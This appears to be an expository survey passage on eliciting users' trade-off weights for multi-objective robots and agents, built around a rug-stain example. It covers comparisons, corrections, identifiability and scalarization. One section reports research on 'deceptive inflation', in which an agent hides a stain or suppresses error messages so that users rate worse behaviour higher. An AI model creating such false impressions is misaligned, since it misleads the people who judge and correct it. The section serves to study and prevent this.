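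The robot can narrow λ further by asking about imaginary routes, such as whether the user would wait five more minutes to avoid one stain. A user with λ = 3 says no, then yes to 2.5 minutes and no to 3.75, so the robot learns that λ is between 2.5 and 3.75. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers reduce its width from 10 to about 0.01.

Real users can't be that precise. If the robot asks about 3.1 minutes, a user with λ = 3 and β = 0.5 has only a 51% chance of answering correctly under the noisy-choice model. A robot that keeps a probability for each value of λ can recover from wrong answers, but it learns almost nothing from questions this close.

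*Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2016) uses a different rule, which picks the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain. The difference between A and C is 4λ − 10 minutes, and between B and C it is 6 − λ. The first has 16 times the variance, so the robot would ask about A and C, although it can already predict the answer with 75% confidence. This rule can therefore skip the question that would settle the route.

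### One policy for every weight

A better estimate of λ is useful only if the robot can act on it. In the rug example it just picks another route, but a robot controlled by a neural network might need millions of new training steps for each value of λ.

A *weight-conditioned policy* avoids this by taking the weight vector as an input, along with what the robot observes. In training, the designer draws new weights at random for each attempt and rewards the agent with the weighted sum. Afterwards, anyone can change the robot's behaviour by changing the weights, without changing the network, so the user's feedback has to determine only a few numbers.

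The agent can also learn about the user and the task at the same time. Hayes and colleagues contrast this interactive approach with fixing the weights before training and with letting the user pick from a finished set of policies. In the interactive approach, the user sees which trade-offs are achievable before committing to one, and the agent can focus on policies the user might want.

### Interactive Thompson sampling

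An early algorithm of this kind is interactive Thompson sampling, which dates from 2017. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, describe and extend it. It applies to *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options whose average outcomes it doesn't know at first. Their example is an ambulance service trying out deployment plans that differ in response time, fuel cost and stress on the drivers. The algorithm works as follows:

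1. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the average outcomes of each option and another over the user's weights.
2. It draws two random guesses from these distributions, each covering both outcomes and weights, and finds the best option under each guess.
3. If the guesses favour different options, it asks the user to compare the two.
4. It takes the option that one of the guesses favours, records the outcome and starts again.

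If the rug robot knows the outcomes of the three routes and considers every λ from 0 to 10 equally likely, its two guesses at λ make different routes best 60% of the time. If the user then says they prefer B to C, the figure drops to 35%. Once the robot is sure that λ is between 4/3 and 6, every guess makes B best, so the robot stops asking because no answer could change its choice.

Roijers and colleagues report that the algorithm needs about as many trials as ordinary Thompson sampling does with a single objective. Their extension reduces pointless questions by skipping pairs in which one option is better on every objective and by waiting until the two options' recorded outcomes differ significantly.

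Interactive Thompson sampling models utility as a weighted sum. In one test, the user's utility was proportional to the product of two objectives, so an option that scored 0.4 on both was best. Other options scored 0.9 on one objective and 0.1 on the other. Every weighted sum ranks one of these above the balanced option, and the algorithm's regret kept growing. The extension handled this case by using a Gaussian process, which can represent utility functions of almost any shape.

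### Asking about one policy at a time

A question can also be about a single policy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *IMO3*, ask the designer of an online service whether a policy's estimated results are acceptable. They first compute the best policy for each of many random weight vectors, then choose how often to ask about each policy so that the answers determine the weights as precisely as possible. The estimates come from past data, so nobody has to experience a bad policy.

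The limit on regret includes one part that shrinks exponentially with the number of questions and another that depends on the amount of past data. A robot that misjudges how many stains a route leaves therefore can't correct the error by asking more questions about λ. The researchers also tried adapting the choice of policies as answers came in, but this didn't improve the results.

Numerical ratings would contain more information. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) studies agents that observe both the user's overall utility and the outcome on each objective after each choice. If a user said route A was as bad overall as spending 22 minutes, the robot could solve 10 + 4λ = 22 and find λ = 3 from one answer. But Roijers and colleagues point out that the numbers people give can depend on irrelevant circumstances. Comparisons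 are more stable, though each one shows only which option is better, not by how much.

### Measuring how much better

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) recover the missing amounts from comparisons alone. Their method requires that a "do nothing" policy score zero on every objective and that no policy score below zero on any of them.

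The rug example fits if the robot counts a route's benefits instead of its drawbacks. Suppose that if the robot does nothing, the user moves the box by hand, which takes 24 minutes and leaves five stains. The value of a route is then the minutes it saves plus λ times the stains it avoids.

| Policy | Minutes saved | Stains avoided | Value if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route A | 14 | 1 | 17 |
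| Route B | 10 | 4 | **22** |
| Route C | 4 | 5 | 19 |

The user can tell two policies apart only if their values differ by more than a threshold ε, and otherwise calls them indistinguishable. Suppose ε is half a minute. The algorithm has four steps:

1. **Choose a benchmark.** The robot finds the best policy for each objective alone, which is A for minutes and C for stains. It asks which the user prefers. A user with λ = 3 prefers C, so C is the benchmark.
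2. **Choose policies whose outcomes span the possible ones.** The robot looks for directions that the outcomes of its chosen policies don't cover, and adds the policy that goes furthest in one of them. It stops when every possible outcome is a weighted combination of the chosen ones. Here it adds only A. This step needs no questions.
3. **Estimate value ratios.** The robot asks the user to compare A with a gamble that takes route C with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The gamble is worth 19p. The user prefers A when p is 0.5 or 0.75, but can't tell the two apart when p is 0.875. A is therefore worth about 0.875 times as much as C. If A had been worth more than C, the robot would have mixed A with doing nothing instead.
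4. **Solve for the weights.** The ratio gives 14 + λ = 0.875 × (4 + 5λ), so λ is about 3.11.

The robot takes route B, although it never asked about B. The search also has to rule out ratios of 1 and above, so the total is seven comparisons. Ordinary comparisons among the three routes could only have placed this user's λ between 2.5 and 6. With the gambles, the search could only have stopped at an estimate between 2.86 and 3.15.

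The choice of policies in the first two steps limits the damage from small errors. If the benchmark were worth almost nothing to the user, the robot couldn't measure other values against it. If two chosen policies were nearly identical, the user couldn't tell them apart, and the robot might conclude that the objective on which they differ has no weight. Taking the best policy for each objective isn't always enough, because their outcomes may not span those of all other policies.

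For k objectives, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to k × log(k/ε). Each extra objective needs at most one more search, and halving ε adds about one question to each search. For a fixed number of objectives, the guaranteed limit on regret shrinks only as the cube root of ε, so halving that limit requires a user who can detect differences an eighth as large. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better guarantee is possible.

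The gambles are also strange to ask about. The user has to decide whether route A every day is better than route C on seven days out of eight, with no help on the eighth. Someone who dislikes unpredictability may reject the gamble for that reason, which would distort the ratio and therefore λ. Some products can be physically diluted instead, and Shao and colleagues suggest mixing coffee with water to find a person's favourite beans. They did not test the method with people, and they assume that users never make mistakes on differences larger than ε.

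### Why one trip is a poor sample

To compare policies, the user has to know what they do. A policy may be a long table of situations and actions, which few people could judge. The robot could show one trip from each policy instead, but a single trip can mislead. If one policy produces good and bad trips at random and another always produces mediocre ones, the user's answer depends on whether the robot happens to show a good or bad trip from the first policy.

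Shao and colleagues give the example of getting to an airport. The drive takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten, but three hours if there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, but a single drive would look either 20 minutes better than the subway or two hours worse.

They therefore describe each policy by a few trips, each with a probability, like the two drives above. With k objectives, k + 1 trips are always enough to reproduce a policy's average outcome exactly. Their algorithm builds the trips one step at a time. After each step it drops surplus trips and adjusts the probabilities of the rest so that the average stays the same.

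A random sample of trips would also come close to the average, but it could miss rare events. A user who cares only about crashes might never see one and so have no reason to prefer the safer policy.

### Weights from demonstrations, comparisons and words

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, measured how well different kinds of feedback recover the weights. They trained a robot to search for an object in 10,000 simulated houses, using a single policy that takes the weights as input. The weights cover five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and safety, which includes avoiding collisions. In one example, the robot has to search at midnight without waking a child.

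Given a demonstration, they looked for the weights that would make the policy most likely to take the same actions. For comparisons between pairs of trips, they used the noisy-choice model. They also asked people to compare two groups of trips, with the robot using the same weights for every trip in a group. Finally, they had ChatGPT turn a written instruction into weights.

Human experts set the correct weights for five scenarios, each of which put one or two objectives first. Similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between the recovered weights and the experts', which is 1 when the proportions match exactly. The researchers also described a scenario to people and showed them two trips, one made for that scenario and one for another. The win rate is how often people chose the matching trip, so guessing would give 50%.

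| Feedback | Amount | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Comparisons of single trips | 50 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Comparisons of single trips | 500 | 0.897 | not reported |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | **0.935** | **65.0%** |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| Instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Fifty comparisons of single trips did worse than no feedback. A robot that gave all five objectives equal weight would have a similarity of at least 0.447, whatever the correct weights were. The fitted weights were also highly concentrated, so the method had probably put nearly all the weight on one objective, sometimes the wrong one.

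Comparing groups of trips worked much better than comparing single trips for the same amount of watching. Fifty pairs of single trips, 25 pairs of groups of two and 10 pairs of groups of five all contain 100 trips. The result fits Shao and colleagues' argument that people need several trips to judge a policy.

Similarity predicted people's choices imperfectly. The written instruction had lower similarity than the demonstration but a higher win rate. The best win rate was only 15 percentage points above guessing.

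The weights also left out the task itself, because Hwang and colleagues treated finding the object as a default expectation that users couldn't trade against anything. Yet giving safety four times the weight of every other objective lowered the success rate from 60% to 50% over 100 test episodes. Users gave feedback on how they ranked speed, exploration and safety, but not on how many failed searches they would accept for fewer collisions.

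### When the agent must also learn the objectives

All these methods assume the robot can already measure stains, collisions and minutes. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and learn the measures from comparisons too. Each question asks which of two short stretches of behaviour is better under a given weight vector. If all the weight is on stains, for example, the answer shows which behaviour leaves fewer stains.

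A neural network learns to score each action on each objective, so that the weighted totals predict the teacher's answers. The agent trains a weight-conditioned policy on these scores and keeps collecting answers as the policy improves. In each round of questions, the teacher judged 300 pairs under each of ten weight vectors, for a total of 3,000 answers.

Mu and colleagues used a program as the teacher, which computed its answers from the true rewards. They compared their agent, which learned from those answers, with one that received the true rewards directly. The two agents had similar average utility on two of three standard test problems, and the learning agent came close on the third. It had higher average utility on a simulated energy-storage task and a simulated highway. The teacher's answers contained no information beyond the true rewards, so the learned scores must have been easier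 to optimize.

This method learns the objectives but not λ. The teacher answers using weights given in the question, so a person would have to imagine being someone who would wait exactly three minutes to avoid a stain. To find a particular user's λ, the agent would still need comparisons in which users apply their own weights.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns from several teachers who want different things. In one test with a simulated running robot, one teacher wanted speed and another wanted the robot to save energy. LEMUR trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers, then trains six policies that each weight the teachers differently. An automatic search adjusts these weights to spread the policies out, without using the teachers' answers.

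In four simulated environments with scripted teachers, LEMUR came closest to matching the performance of an agent that knew the true rewards. An agent that pooled all the answers into one reward model made little progress because the answers contradicted each other. Mu and colleagues' method, which also had to learn from pooled answers, did less well than LEMUR.

The scoring favoured sets of policies, however, because Adikari and colleagues counted each teacher's best result from any policy in the set. The figures therefore don't show that any single policy satisfied both teachers. Mu and colleagues' method also had six policies, so that comparison is fairer than those with single-policy methods. On hypervolume, a standard measure of how good and varied a set of policies is, LEMUR was clearly ahead in one environment and about level in the other three.

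Learning the objectives takes far more questions than finding λ. LEMUR normally used 3,900 questions per teacher. It learned adequate policies for the running robot with 260, and reasonable ones when 15% of the answers were wrong. Choosing the most informative pairs of clips was only modestly better than choosing pairs at random, and the length of the clips mattered more.

Two of the researchers also acted as teachers for the running robot. Following written instructions, one favoured fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each judged 200 pairs of short videos in under half an hour. Policies trained on only one teacher's answers either bounded forward or moved in a low crouch, and LEMUR produced a policy between the two. Because the teachers knew the method and had been assigned their preferences, the test mainly shows that the workload is manageable.

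A user of LEMUR expresses an exchange rate only when finally picking one of the six policies. If one teacher had judged the rug robot's speed and another its stains, and the finished set contained routes A, B and C, picking B would place the user's λ between 4/3 and 6. The robot could then narrow that range with a few more comparisons, because it would already have learned to measure both objectives.

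## When can feedback determine the weight at all?

Good questions narrow the range of λ quickly, but some uncertainty can remain however often the user answers them. Two values of λ may lead to the same choices, a strong preference may look like careful answering, or the user may be unable to see some of the side effects.

### Users who rank every route the same way

Error-free choices among routes A, B and C can't distinguish a user with λ = 3 from one with λ = 5. This doesn't matter in the first house, because route B is best for both users.

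Suppose the robot has to choose, in another house, between a 10-minute route with two stains and an 18-minute route with none. The user with λ = 3 prefers the quick route (equivalent to 16 minutes, compared with 18), and the user with λ = 5 prefers the clean one (18 minutes, compared with the equivalent of 20). A robot that has learned only from the three routes has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves either user worse off by the equivalent of 2 minutes.

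The two routes in the new house are equally good at λ = 4, so a choice between them also narrows the robot's range for λ, from 2.5–6 to either 2.5–4 or 4–6. Every pair in which one route is quicker and the other cleaner has a threshold, the value of λ at which the two are equally good. Error-free choices narrow λ to a small range only if there are thresholds just below and just above its true value.

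Larian and colleagues describe two small grid worlds that contain the same two kinds of cell in different layouts. Weights learned from optimal behaviour in the first layout also work in the second, but weights learned in the second can fail in the first. They also prove that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than unlimited corrections, demonstrations or emergency stops, because a comparison can involve any two behaviours. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because each demonstration implies a preference over many alternatives.

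### Side effects that always come with delay

Now suppose the robot has muddy wheels that leave a stain every five minutes. Its routes take 10 minutes with 2 stains, 15 minutes with 3, or 20 minutes with 4. The cost of each route is

minutes + λ × minutes / 5 = minutes × (1 + λ/5).

Everyone prefers the shortest route, whether λ is 0 or 100, so error-free choices reveal nothing about how much the user minds stains.

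How often the user errs doesn't help either. The first route is better than the second by 5 + λ minutes and better than the third by twice that, so comparing it with the third adds no information that could separate the weight on time from the weight on stains.

Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this result for weighted sums of features. Each comparison has a list of feature differences. Here the lists are (5, 1) and (10, 2), which lie on the same line through the origin. Feedback can reveal the weights only in directions that these differences cover. An environment that adds a new direction, such as one where the robot can clean its wheels before one of the trips, can rule out weights that no amount of feedback in the original environment could.

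A feature that rarely varies causes a similar problem. In one simulation, an agent had to avoid lava, but randomly chosen pairs of paths seldom differed in whether they touched it. Many comparisons were therefore uninformative about the most important weight. Emergency stops worked better because they tended to come just before the agent entered the lava.

The robot also needs people to compare side effects with task performance. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people only compare poems with poems and code with code, their answers provide no basis for comparing a poem with code. Similarly, a robot that only asks which of two stains is worse and which of two clean routes is quicker learns nothing about how many minutes a stain is worth.

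### A strong preference or a consistent user

When users sometimes err, the frequency of their choices contains information about the size of their preferences. The *log-odds* of an answer are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the opposite answer. Under the noisy-choice model, they equal β times the difference in utility:

- B over A: β(3λ − 4)
- B over C: β(6 − λ)

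Suppose the user prefers B to A 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. That rate could come from a user who strongly dislikes stains but chooses carelessly, or from one who slightly prefers B and chooses carefully. Each row of the table fits that rate equally well.

| λ | β that fits the first comparison | Predicted preference for B over C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 65% |
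| 8 | 0.05 | 48% |

Every λ above 4/3 has a β that fits. More answers to the first question would measure the 73% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which row is right.

The second comparison does. If the user prefers B to C 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2, so

(6 − λ) / (3λ − 4) = 2,

which gives λ = 2. Substituting this into the first equation gives β × 2 = 1, so β = 0.5.

With 100 answers to each question, the estimate of λ would have a standard error of about 0.16. That assumes the user errs independently each time, but a real person would remember the previous answer and probably repeat it.

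The calculation also requires the robot to know how long each route takes and to assume that every stain carries the same penalty. If each route could have its own penalty, the same answers would fit any β. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a related result for comparisons of language-model responses. Known margins between responses, in fixed units of reward, can determine how noisy the comparisons are, unless the margins could equally be differences between fixed scores for each response. A single comparison is never enough. The theorem treats the model's comparison scores as given, although real data contain only people's answers.

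If the weight on time is also unknown, the robot has to fix the scale of the weights by convention, as in Bobu and colleagues' method. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) and *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) take the same approach. Fixing the scale doesn't affect λ, which is the ratio of the two weights.

Fixing β at a guessed value is riskier. From the first comparison alone, a robot that assumes β = 1 would estimate λ at 1.67, while one that assumes β = 0.1 would estimate it at 4.67. In simulations, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) estimated people's utilities and the size of their errors together, and both estimates converged to the true values. When the paper instead fixed the error size at a wrong value, the results depended heavily on the value chosen.

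### When consistency varies between questions

The two-comparison calculation assumes the same β for both questions. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that people pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. A choice may be close to 50–50 because the options are about equally good, or because an important difference is hard to notice.

If β can differ between the two questions about routes, any λ between 4/3 and 6 fits the answers. For example, λ = 3 fits if β is 0.2 for the first question and 0.67 for the second. The robot could have inferred the same range for λ from learning that B is best, so the frequencies add no information about λ. If the user may also have a habit such as choosing the first option listed, any λ at all can fit.

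A model that assumes a single β for every comparison can even reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three options worth 2, 1 and 0. People favour the better option in every pair, but they do so much more consistently when comparing the second with the third. A standard model then ranks the second option above the first.

The best evidence that β varies between people comes from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. In Xing's analysis, the most consistent person was six times as sensitive to the same difference as the least consistent. This was a test of perception, so it doesn't show how much β varies when people weigh minutes against stains, but it suggests that a robot shouldn't use one user's β for another.

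### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Treating the reward as a weighted sum of known features is a strong assumption. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) drop it and allow a different reward for every combination of situation, action and result. They then ask what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited feedback, a known β and a correct model of how people choose.

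| Feedback | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations covering every situation | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy demonstrations covering every situation | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for unreachable events |
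| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least everything in the previous row, and the scale of the rewards |

*Potential shaping* assigns each situation a number, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step. Over a complete run these additions cancel, except for an amount set by the starting point, so they never change which policy is best.

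Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of errors shows how large a preference is. This requires seeing every comparison many times. It also depends on the exact formula for the errors, and many other kinds of error would not reveal the size.

Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless if every remaining reward function gives the same answer to the question at hand. Most of these sources are enough to find the best policy in the environment where the feedback came from, except error-free comparisons when chance affects the results.

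In the rug example, suppose the robot can take route C or head for a door that is open half the time. If the door is open, the robot takes route B, and if not, route A. Users with λ = 3 and λ = 5 rank the three routes identically, but trying the door has an average cost of 19.5 for the user with λ = 3 and 24.5 for the user with λ = 5. Route C has a cost of 20 for both, so only the user with λ = 3 should want the robot to try the door. Shao and colleagues use gambles in their questions, and answers to these questions can distinguish the two users.

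Ambiguity about the reward may be harmless in one environment but not in another. Suppose an action stains the rug half the time, and the robot learns that the action's average reward is −2. The reward could be −4 for a stain and 0 for no stain, or the reverse. In a house where the action always leaves a stain, the first version gives −4 and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be completely unconstrained for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed.

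### What changes with known features

A weighted sum removes much of this freedom. If the penalty is 0 for a clean rug and λ for each stain, an average reward of −2 from a 50% chance of a stain means that λ = 4. The same λ applies in the house where the stain is certain.

Potential shaping is possible only if the features can represent it. For example, a robot might have a feature for progress towards its destination. All complete routes make the same total progress, so the weight on that feature doesn't affect which route is best, and comparing complete routes can't reveal it.

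Error-free choices still only narrow λ to a range, and feedback still can't separate the weights of features that always change together. But if β is known, noisy comparisons determine the weights in every direction that the feature differences cover. If β is unknown but constant, they determine the ratios between those weights, which is all the robot needs to find λ. All this holds only if the list of features is complete and their effects are additive.

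### Separating preferences from irrationality

These results also assume that users tend to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which includes any biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour.

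Suppose a user always chooses route B. They may have λ = 3 and choose well, or they may want nothing and choose B out of habit. They may also have the opposite preferences and always pick the option they like least. Any reward function is consistent with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. Watching the user in more houses doesn't help, since reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every house.

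Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. A planner that copies the person's behaviour, paired with a reward that is always zero, needs hardly more code than the behaviour itself. Negating both the planner and the reward function in a reasonable explanation leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

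Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation is longer than these alternatives, because it has to describe each human bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that an agent needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that observation alone can't supply them.

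This last part of the argument is not a proof. A complicated explanation can be the simplest one that fits, and similar reasoning would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe. But this objection leaves unclear how simplicity could distinguish a set of preferences from its exact opposite. To tell them apart, the agent needs an assumption, such as that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. In the noisy-choice model, this means that β is positive.

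Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and add the assumption that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the agent knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

Knowing what the person wants in some tasks could also help the rug robot. It could ask the user to pick the quicker of two clean routes that differ by 4 minutes. If the user is right 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2, so 4β = 2 and β = 0.5. A single comparison of A and B, with log-odds of 1, then gives 0.5(3λ − 4) = 1, so λ = 2. This works only if the user is equally careful when stains are involved.

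Shah and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. They trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then used it to infer the reward. This was sometimes better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's planning errors outweighed the benefit. They recommend combining learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

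A known bias can even make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a rational person who would move away from a hole whatever rewards lay beyond it. An optimistic person would risk falling in to reach the larger reward, so an agent that knows about the optimism can infer what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect every model of human behaviour to be somewhat inaccurate, so they study how large a model's errors can be before it leads to wrong conclusions.

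### Side effects the user cannot see

A user can respond only to what they see or suspect. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people who compare behaviours after seeing only part of what happened. They judge each behaviour by its expected value, given what they saw and what they believe about the rest.

Suppose the robot can turn a stained rug over. When the rug looks clean, the user thinks there is a 25% chance of a stain underneath. Their choices show that they value a clean-looking rug at −2 minutes. This is an average, so it fits several pairs of values:

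| Value of a clean rug | Value of a hidden stain | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −2 |
| −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −4 | +4 | −2 |

The last row would give the robot a reason to stain the rug and turn it over. Lang and colleagues prove that, even if the agent knows the user's beliefs exactly, unlimited comparisons can't rule out a change in the values if some reward function can produce it and it averages to zero for everything the user might see. If the only such change is zero, the comparisons determine the value of every behaviour, up to a constant that doesn't affect the best policy.

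If the robot knows that a clean rug has a value of zero, only the first row remains, and λ is 8. But this assumes the user thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden stain. If the user thinks the chance is 50%, the same choices mean that λ is 4. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no other ambiguity, small errors about the user's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

An agent that assumes the user sees everything can learn to create a false impression, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. Suppose a user with λ = 8 thinks there is a 25% chance of a stain under any clean-looking rug. A 10-minute route that leaves one hidden stain has a true penalty of 18, but the user estimates it at 12. The user estimates the penalty of a 14-minute route with no stains at 16, and so chooses the worse route.

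The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent does too much to prove that it has done well. On the clean route, the robot could spend an extra minute showing the user both sides of the rug. The user would prefer this because the cost would be 15 instead of an apparent 16, even though the rug was clean anyway. Lang and colleagues prove that, when observations are deterministic, a learned policy that is not truly optimal has at least one of these problems compared with any optimal policy that looks worse to the user.

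The researchers tested their theory on simulated agents that installed software and could hide error messages or produce long logs. Agents that ignored what the user couldn't see learned the wrong behaviour in all four cases. Agents that accounted for it learned the best behaviour in three, although the researchers attribute one of these to luck, because the feedback had left the values ambiguous. The simulated users' beliefs were known exactly, which would be hard with real people.

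### Combining kinds of feedback

Combining two sources of feedback reduces ambiguity when each rules out something the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general, but they also find that most sources leave similar ambiguities within one environment. Changing the environment may therefore help more than changing the type of question.

Larian and colleagues built a teaching method on this idea. A simulated teacher who knows the true weights picks a few environments that together cover all the available constraints, and then the feedback to give in each. In a simple grid world, the teacher needed four to seven environments on average, and the learned weights caused no regret in new layouts. The agent did much worse with the same amount of feedback spread evenly over the environments. A real user doesn't know λ as a number and couldn't plan lessons this way, but the robot could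 look for rooms in which the remaining values of λ lead to different routes.

*MAVRL* (2026) combined four types of feedback in a grid world. Demonstrations were informative only along the expert's path. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes overrated places the agent only passed through. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified what to avoid. With all four, the agent closely reconstructed the true reward.

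Response times can supply information that the answers lack. In the experiment with the bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing found that a single answer contained almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time contained some. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that response times whose distribution meets a certain condition can reveal which option a person prefers, without any assumptions about the form of the errors. A slow answer could still have other causes, such as distraction.

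People can also say when they can't decide. In the rug example, a user who can't choose between B and C probably has a λ close to 6, whereas a forced choice would only show whether λ is above or below 6. In simulations in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026), allowing such answers considerably reduced the number of questions needed.

Flanigan and Si also identify preferences that comparisons of single cases can't reveal. Suppose two people share a house, and one of them wants the robot to divide its stains fairly between their rooms. For any single trip, this person may not care which room gets the stain, because the fair choice depends on all the other trips. Flanigan and Si prove that an agent can't detect the strongest preferences of this kind from case-by-case comparisons, even if it knows they might exist. They suggest asking people to state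 such priorities directly.

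## What if no single weight describes the user?

Suppose a locked door blocks route B, and the robot has to choose among route A (10 minutes, 4 stains), route C (20 minutes, no stains) and a new route B′ (18 minutes, 1 stain). This user accepts at most one stain per trip and otherwise wants the box to arrive as soon as possible. Route A leaves too many stains and C is slower than B′, so the user wants B′.

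No value of λ makes B′ the best route. Its cost is lower than A's only when 18 + λ < 10 + 4λ, which means λ > 8/3, and lower than C's only when 18 + λ < 20, which means λ < 2.

| Route | Minutes | Stains | Cost if λ = 2 | Cost if λ = 2.5 | Cost if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | **18** | **20** | 22 |
| B′ | 18 | 1 | 20 | 20.5 | 21 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 20 | **20** | **20** |

### Corrections that fit no weight

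With this user, a robot that uses the basic correction rule keeps switching between A and C. With a step size of 0.2 and λ starting at zero, five corrections from A to B′ raise λ to 3, and the robot switches to C. The user then corrects C to B′, which adds a stain, so λ falls by 0.2 each time. After three of these corrections, λ is 2.4 and the robot goes back to A. One more correction raises λ to 3, and the cycle repeats. The robot never proposes B′, so the user has to correct every trip. A smaller step size delays the first switch but doesn't stop the cycle. The regret guarantee from coactive learning doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the user's utility is a weighted sum.

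The robot could easily mistake this for noise. In each cycle the user makes one correction from A and three from C. The noisy-choice model fits those four corrections best when β is zero, so the user appears to choose at random despite never having made a mistake.

Repeating the questions can distinguish the two explanations. A careless user sometimes reverses an earlier answer, but this user always prefers B′ to both A and C. Under the noisy-choice model, no λ makes B′ the more likely answer to both questions. If the user keeps choosing B′ in both, either utility is not a weighted sum of minutes and stains, or B′ appeals to the user for some other reason that the robot doesn't measure. Testing similar trade-offs in another room would help rule out the second possibility.

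### Why linear weights miss some options

Suppose the robot took route A on one trip in four and C on the rest. Its trips would average one stain, the same as B′, and 17.5 minutes, half a minute less than B′. The mixture's average weighted sum lies between those of A and C, so at least one of the two routes has a weighted sum no higher than the mixture's and therefore lower than that of B′. Linear weights can select only options that no such mixture beats. These options form the *convex hull*, which can leave out Pareto-optimal options such as B′.

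The problem also occurs outside the invented rug examples. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a case with three Pareto-optimal policies for deciding whom to treat, only two of which can be found with linear weights.

*Chebyshev scalarization* avoids the problem by scoring each option on its worst weighted shortfall from an ideal. In the rug example, the ideal is 10 minutes and no stains. If a stain counts for 5 minutes, A falls short by 20 because of its stains, B′ by 8 because of its delay, and C by 10, so B′ wins because its worst shortfall is the smallest. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), the Chebyshev method found solutions that linear weights missed, but it did better than linear weights in one experiment and worse in the other. Many different weight settings also led to the same solution, which wasted computation.

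### Thresholds, priorities and rising harm

For the user in the example, stains matter only above a *threshold* of one. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study a general version of this preference. The user ranks the objectives and, for each one except the last, sets a level beyond which improvement doesn't matter. The agent compares options on the most important objective first and moves to the next only if they tie. If stains rank first with a threshold of one, B′ and C tie because both are acceptable, and the agent then chooses B′ because it is faster.

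A threshold is an absolute limit, whereas slack is relative to the best the agent could do. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with accepting a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest. A threshold stays the same when the available routes change, but it may become impossible to meet.

A user with a *strict priority* on avoiding stains would not accept even one extra stain, however much time it saved, so they always want C here. Any λ above 2.5 gives the same choice, but no finite λ would match this user's choices in every house.

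Thresholds and strict priorities make an agent sensitive to small errors in its estimates. If the robot estimates that B′ leaves 1.05 stains on average instead of 1, B′ fails the threshold and the robot takes C. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) applied several priority-based rules to side effects and found that noisy estimates interfered with the choice of actions.

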